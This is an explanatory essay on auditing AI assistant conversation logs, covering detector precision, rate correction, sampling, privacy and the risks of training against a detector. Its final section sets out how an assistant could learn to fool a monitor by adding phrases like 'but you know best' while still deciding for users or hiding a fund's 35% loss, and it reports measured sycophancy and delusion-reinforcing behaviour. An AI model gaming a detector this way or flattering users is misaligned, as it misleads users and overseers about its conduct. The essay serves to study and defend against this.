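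The test conversations came from people who had pressed the feedback button, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. This was a sensible way to get enough severe cases, but the sample provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary conversations. Even a grader that flagged none of 50 innocent conversations could have a false-alarm rate of almost 6%. Only one person labelled the conversations, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

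The first stage loses cases as well. Sharma and colleagues ran both the screener and the full grader on 5,000 rated conversations, and the screener removed about 12% of those that the grader scored as moderate or severe on any scale. If the same share of severe belief cases was lost, the rate would rise from 0.076% to about 0.086%. The loss in the main study could have been larger, because the screener removed 93% of conversations there and only 78% in the test. The comparison also assumes the grader's ratings are correct, so it can't detect cases that both models miss.

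### 684 right flags and 4,996 wrong ones

A detector that is usually right about individual conversations can still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose a log has a million conversations, and 0.076% of them (the base rate) have the feature the detector looks for. The detector flags 90% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of the rest (its false-positive rate).

| | Conversations | Flagged |
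|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 760 | 684 |
| Innocent conversations | 999,240 | 4,996 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,680 |

The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only 12% (684 / 5,680). Finding the other 76 real cases would raise precision by only about one percentage point, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 21%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, as long as they still find enough of the real cases.

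The detector in the example is hypothetical. The one that Sharma and colleagues used must have had a false-positive rate well below 0.5% for severe distortion of beliefs, because it flagged only 0.076% of all conversations. But even if it wrongly flagged only 0.038% of innocent conversations, half of its flags would be wrong, and a test on 50 conversations couldn't reveal that.

A model can search a large log for some kinds of content with a very low false-positive rate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had experienced psychological harm. A model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. Two of the researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69 (85%), which leaves only 12 false alarms in the whole collection. They also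 confirmed 82 of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts (62%). But people often state such thoughts outright, and manipulation has no comparable telltale phrase. When the model judged whether the chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, its agreement with the researchers was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08).

Precision also improves where the base rate is higher. If 1% of relationship conversations were real cases, about 65% of the hypothetical detector's flags there would be correct. That assumes its false-positive rate stays at 0.5%, which is doubtful, because an innocent conversation about a divorce looks more like a real case than one about a spreadsheet does.

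Nobody should act against a user or an operator on the basis of one such flag. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use labels to measure how common violations are, but those labels trigger no action against anyone. A separate system enforces the rules.

### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows how often the detector errs can estimate the real rate even though most flags are wrong. The usual method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, subtracts the expected false positives and then allows for missed cases:

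*real rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies an equivalent formula to LLM judges. In the example, the detector flagged 0.568% of conversations, so the estimate is (0.00568 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005), or 0.076%, which matches the true rate.

The auditor never knows the false-positive rate exactly, however, and the answer is extremely sensitive to it:

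| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated real rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.19% |
| 0.5% | 0.076% |
| 0.6% | below zero |

Underestimating the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points makes the problem look two and a half times as common as it is, and overestimating it by the same amount makes the problem look absent. Measuring the rate to within 0.05 points would require people to read about 76,000 conversations without the problem.

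Researchers often report zero when the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it compared scientists' reviews with AI-written ones, and it also assumes that the detector errs equally often throughout the data. In a log audit, a zero that replaces a negative number means that the detector is too noisy to measure the problem, and the report should state this explicitly.

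A detector with low sensitivity can report few or no flags even when failures are present. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judge models that monitor AI agents carrying out transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, although it was known to miss about four in five failures of the kinds present. No formula can recover the real rate from zero flags, so when a company reports almost none, its assistant may be good or its detector may be missing failures.

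It helps to correct the rate only for records that an initial search picks out, rather than for the whole log. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this with police crash reports, about one in a thousand of which mentions pregnancy. Real cases were about a thousand times more common among the reports its search picked out than among all reports, so small errors in the false-positive rate mattered much less. However, the correction covers only the reports that the search found.

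### Which conversations people should read

An auditor can also estimate the real rate by having people read samples of conversations. Reading only flagged conversations shows how many flags are correct, but not how many cases the detector missed. The auditor should therefore divide the log into groups by detector score and take a random sample from each. The table continues the example with invented results for 7,400 conversations that people read.

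| Group | Conversations | Read | Confirmed | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,680 | 400 | 48 | 682 |
| Just below the cutoff | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 60 |
| All others | 974,320 | 5,000 | 0 | 0, possibly up to about 580 |

The estimate is 742 cases, close to the real 760. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last row. The readers found no cases in that row's 5,000 conversations, but each conversation represents about 195 others, so they could easily have missed a few hundred cases. One mistaken confirmation in that group would also add about 195 false cases to the estimate. At least two people should check any case found there, without knowing which group it came from.

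Dobi and colleagues do something similar without fixed groups. They give every Pinterest post some chance of selection, with a higher chance for posts that many people saw or that an existing safety model scores as risky. They then weight each selected post by the inverse of its chance, so a post with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten posts. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. A poor safety model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

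An obvious way to sample a log of conversations is by subject. An auditor could read one in a hundred conversations about relationships, health or money and one in ten thousand about software, then weight the results to correct for the different sampling rates. The auditor can't leave out software conversations completely, because people who start by asking about code sometimes go on to ask about their marriage.

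The auditor should also measure the detector's errors on conversations from this same sample. Dobi and colleagues warn that test cases chosen for convenience can give inaccurate error rates, for instance if risky content is also harder to label. Conversations that users chose to rate have this weakness.

### Users, sessions and languages

A rate can change several times over depending on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly affect such numbers. The clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

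Some harm is visible only across conversations. Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who had 4,761 conversations in total, about 250 each, and half of those conversations had 14 messages or fewer. A coder who read only one of them could miss a belief that had grown for months. OpenAI describes risk that becomes clear only over time as a hard, long-term problem. It has tested safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognize such risk, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, which they call a serious limitation.

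Linking a user's conversations makes false alarms a bigger problem, though. If the hypothetical detector makes independent mistakes, an unaffected user with 250 conversations has a 71% chance of receiving at least one false flag (1 − 0.995²⁵⁰). The auditor should look for repeated flags or a rising trend rather than count a user as affected after a single flag. Linked conversations are also easier to trace to a real person. A company can reduce that risk by linking them under a scrambled code that outsiders never see and releasing only totals per group of users.

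If linking isn't possible, the auditor can at least stop heavy users from dominating the results. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations and filtered them by user, leaving about 639,000. This filtering works for estimating how many people receive poor advice, but it discards the repeated visits that might reveal dependence.

Most of this research leaves out languages other than English. Sharma and colleagues tested their grader only on English, and Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs in other languages. A phrase that sounds submissive in English may be ordinary politeness elsewhere, and a translation may lose the tone that made a reply manipulative. For each language with enough traffic to matter, the auditor needs native speakers to label a sample and should report the detector's error rates separately. Without those error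 rates, the auditor can't tell whether a higher flag rate among Turkish or Hindi speakers reflects the assistant's behaviour or the detector's mistakes.

### Who may see the log

People tell assistants about illnesses, affairs and debts, so companies have good reasons not to hand over transcripts. The companies also have an interest in what an audit finds. Existing studies have dealt with these problems in different ways, but none gives an outsider both a representative sample and the right to read it.

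Moore and colleagues could read the logs in full, because users, relatives and a support organization supplied them. They found, for example, that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and that conversations lasted about twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. But their participants were people who had come to harm, and the study had no comparison group of other heavy users. It therefore can't show how common such cases are, or whether the messages caused the longer conversations.

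A more recent project gave outsiders restricted access to a broad sample. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, researchers from Oxford, the AI evaluator METR and elsewhere could ask their own questions about the data. Anthropic kept the raw conversations, ran the analyses on its own computers and reviewed every output. This arrangement lets outsiders ask questions that the company would not have asked, but they can't open a flagged conversation to check whether the flag is right.

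The gap would be much smaller if companies asked a random sample of users to let outside reviewers read their conversations. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the company can compare the detector's flags in the two groups without anyone reading the refusers' conversations. Moore and colleagues propose that companies also share anonymized records of harmful cases with independent researchers through secure repositories. They want borderline cases included because these might reveal early warning signs.

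A published audit should let readers redo the arithmetic. It should report the number of conversations flagged, read and confirmed in each group, the exact instructions and model version, and the rate before and after correction, with its range. Publishing the instructions, as Sharma and colleagues did, lets other companies measure their own assistants in the same way. It also lets a developer train a model to score well under those instructions, so an auditor should keep some test conversations and a second set of instructions private.

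### Training a model against the detector

A company with a detector will be tempted to use it in training. The model writes several replies to the same message, the detector scores them, and training makes the replies with the lowest scores more likely. This encourages any change that lowers the score, including rewording the same advice, which is often easier than changing it.

Sharma and colleagues found a weakness that such training could exploit. When they had a model grade replies on whether they supported disempowerment, it sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best". A model can add such a phrase to any reply without giving the user anything more to help them decide, though it may do a little good by reminding users that the decision is theirs.

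Suppose an assistant makes 100 users' decisions for them. The detector flags 90% of the replies that lack the phrase and 20% of those that include it. Before training, 10 of the replies include the phrase, and the detector flags 83 (0.9 × 90 + 0.2 × 10). After training, 90 include it, and the detector flags 27 (0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 90). Flags fall by about two thirds, even though the assistant still makes the decision for all 100 users.

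The same thing could happen to the assistant in the funds conversation. If the company trained it against a detector for predictions of regret and remarks about friends, it might answer the user's worry about risk with "It's entirely your decision, though growth is where investors usually make up ground." A coder looking for those techniques would find nothing, and the user still wouldn't know that the fund had once lost 35% in a year.

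Leaving the detector out of training doesn't solve the original problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. A preference model scores replies so that training can favour the better ones. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering ones appeared.

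Anthropic has used findings from a log to design training, rather than simply penalizing flagged words. Its 2026 study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic invented training scenarios based on the ways people push back, and another copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's constitution. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic in relationship conversations half as often as Opus 4.6.

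The improvement is probably real to some extent, since the models' answers differ in substance in one of Anthropic's examples. When a user asked whether their texts were clingy, an earlier model changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. But a Claude model graded the training replies and automated graders also measured the result, so both could miss the same problems. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't say how much of the change came from the new training data, since much else differs between the models.

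Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the earlier part of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and grading what they wrote next. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses a similar method with 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with such spirals. These tests are harder to pass than a single invented prompt, because the model has to change the direction of a conversation that is already going wrong. But if a stock phrase can fool the grader, it would do so in these tests too.

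Measurements that don't depend on phrasing are a better safeguard. For the investment assistant, the auditor can count how many replies to a question about risk mention the 35% loss, and compare how often the assistant recommends the growth fund with and without the commission. Reviewers can also read a sample of replies from before and after the training without knowing which model wrote each one. If flags have fallen by two thirds but the assistant mentions the loss no more often than before, the training has mostly taught it to avoid the detector.
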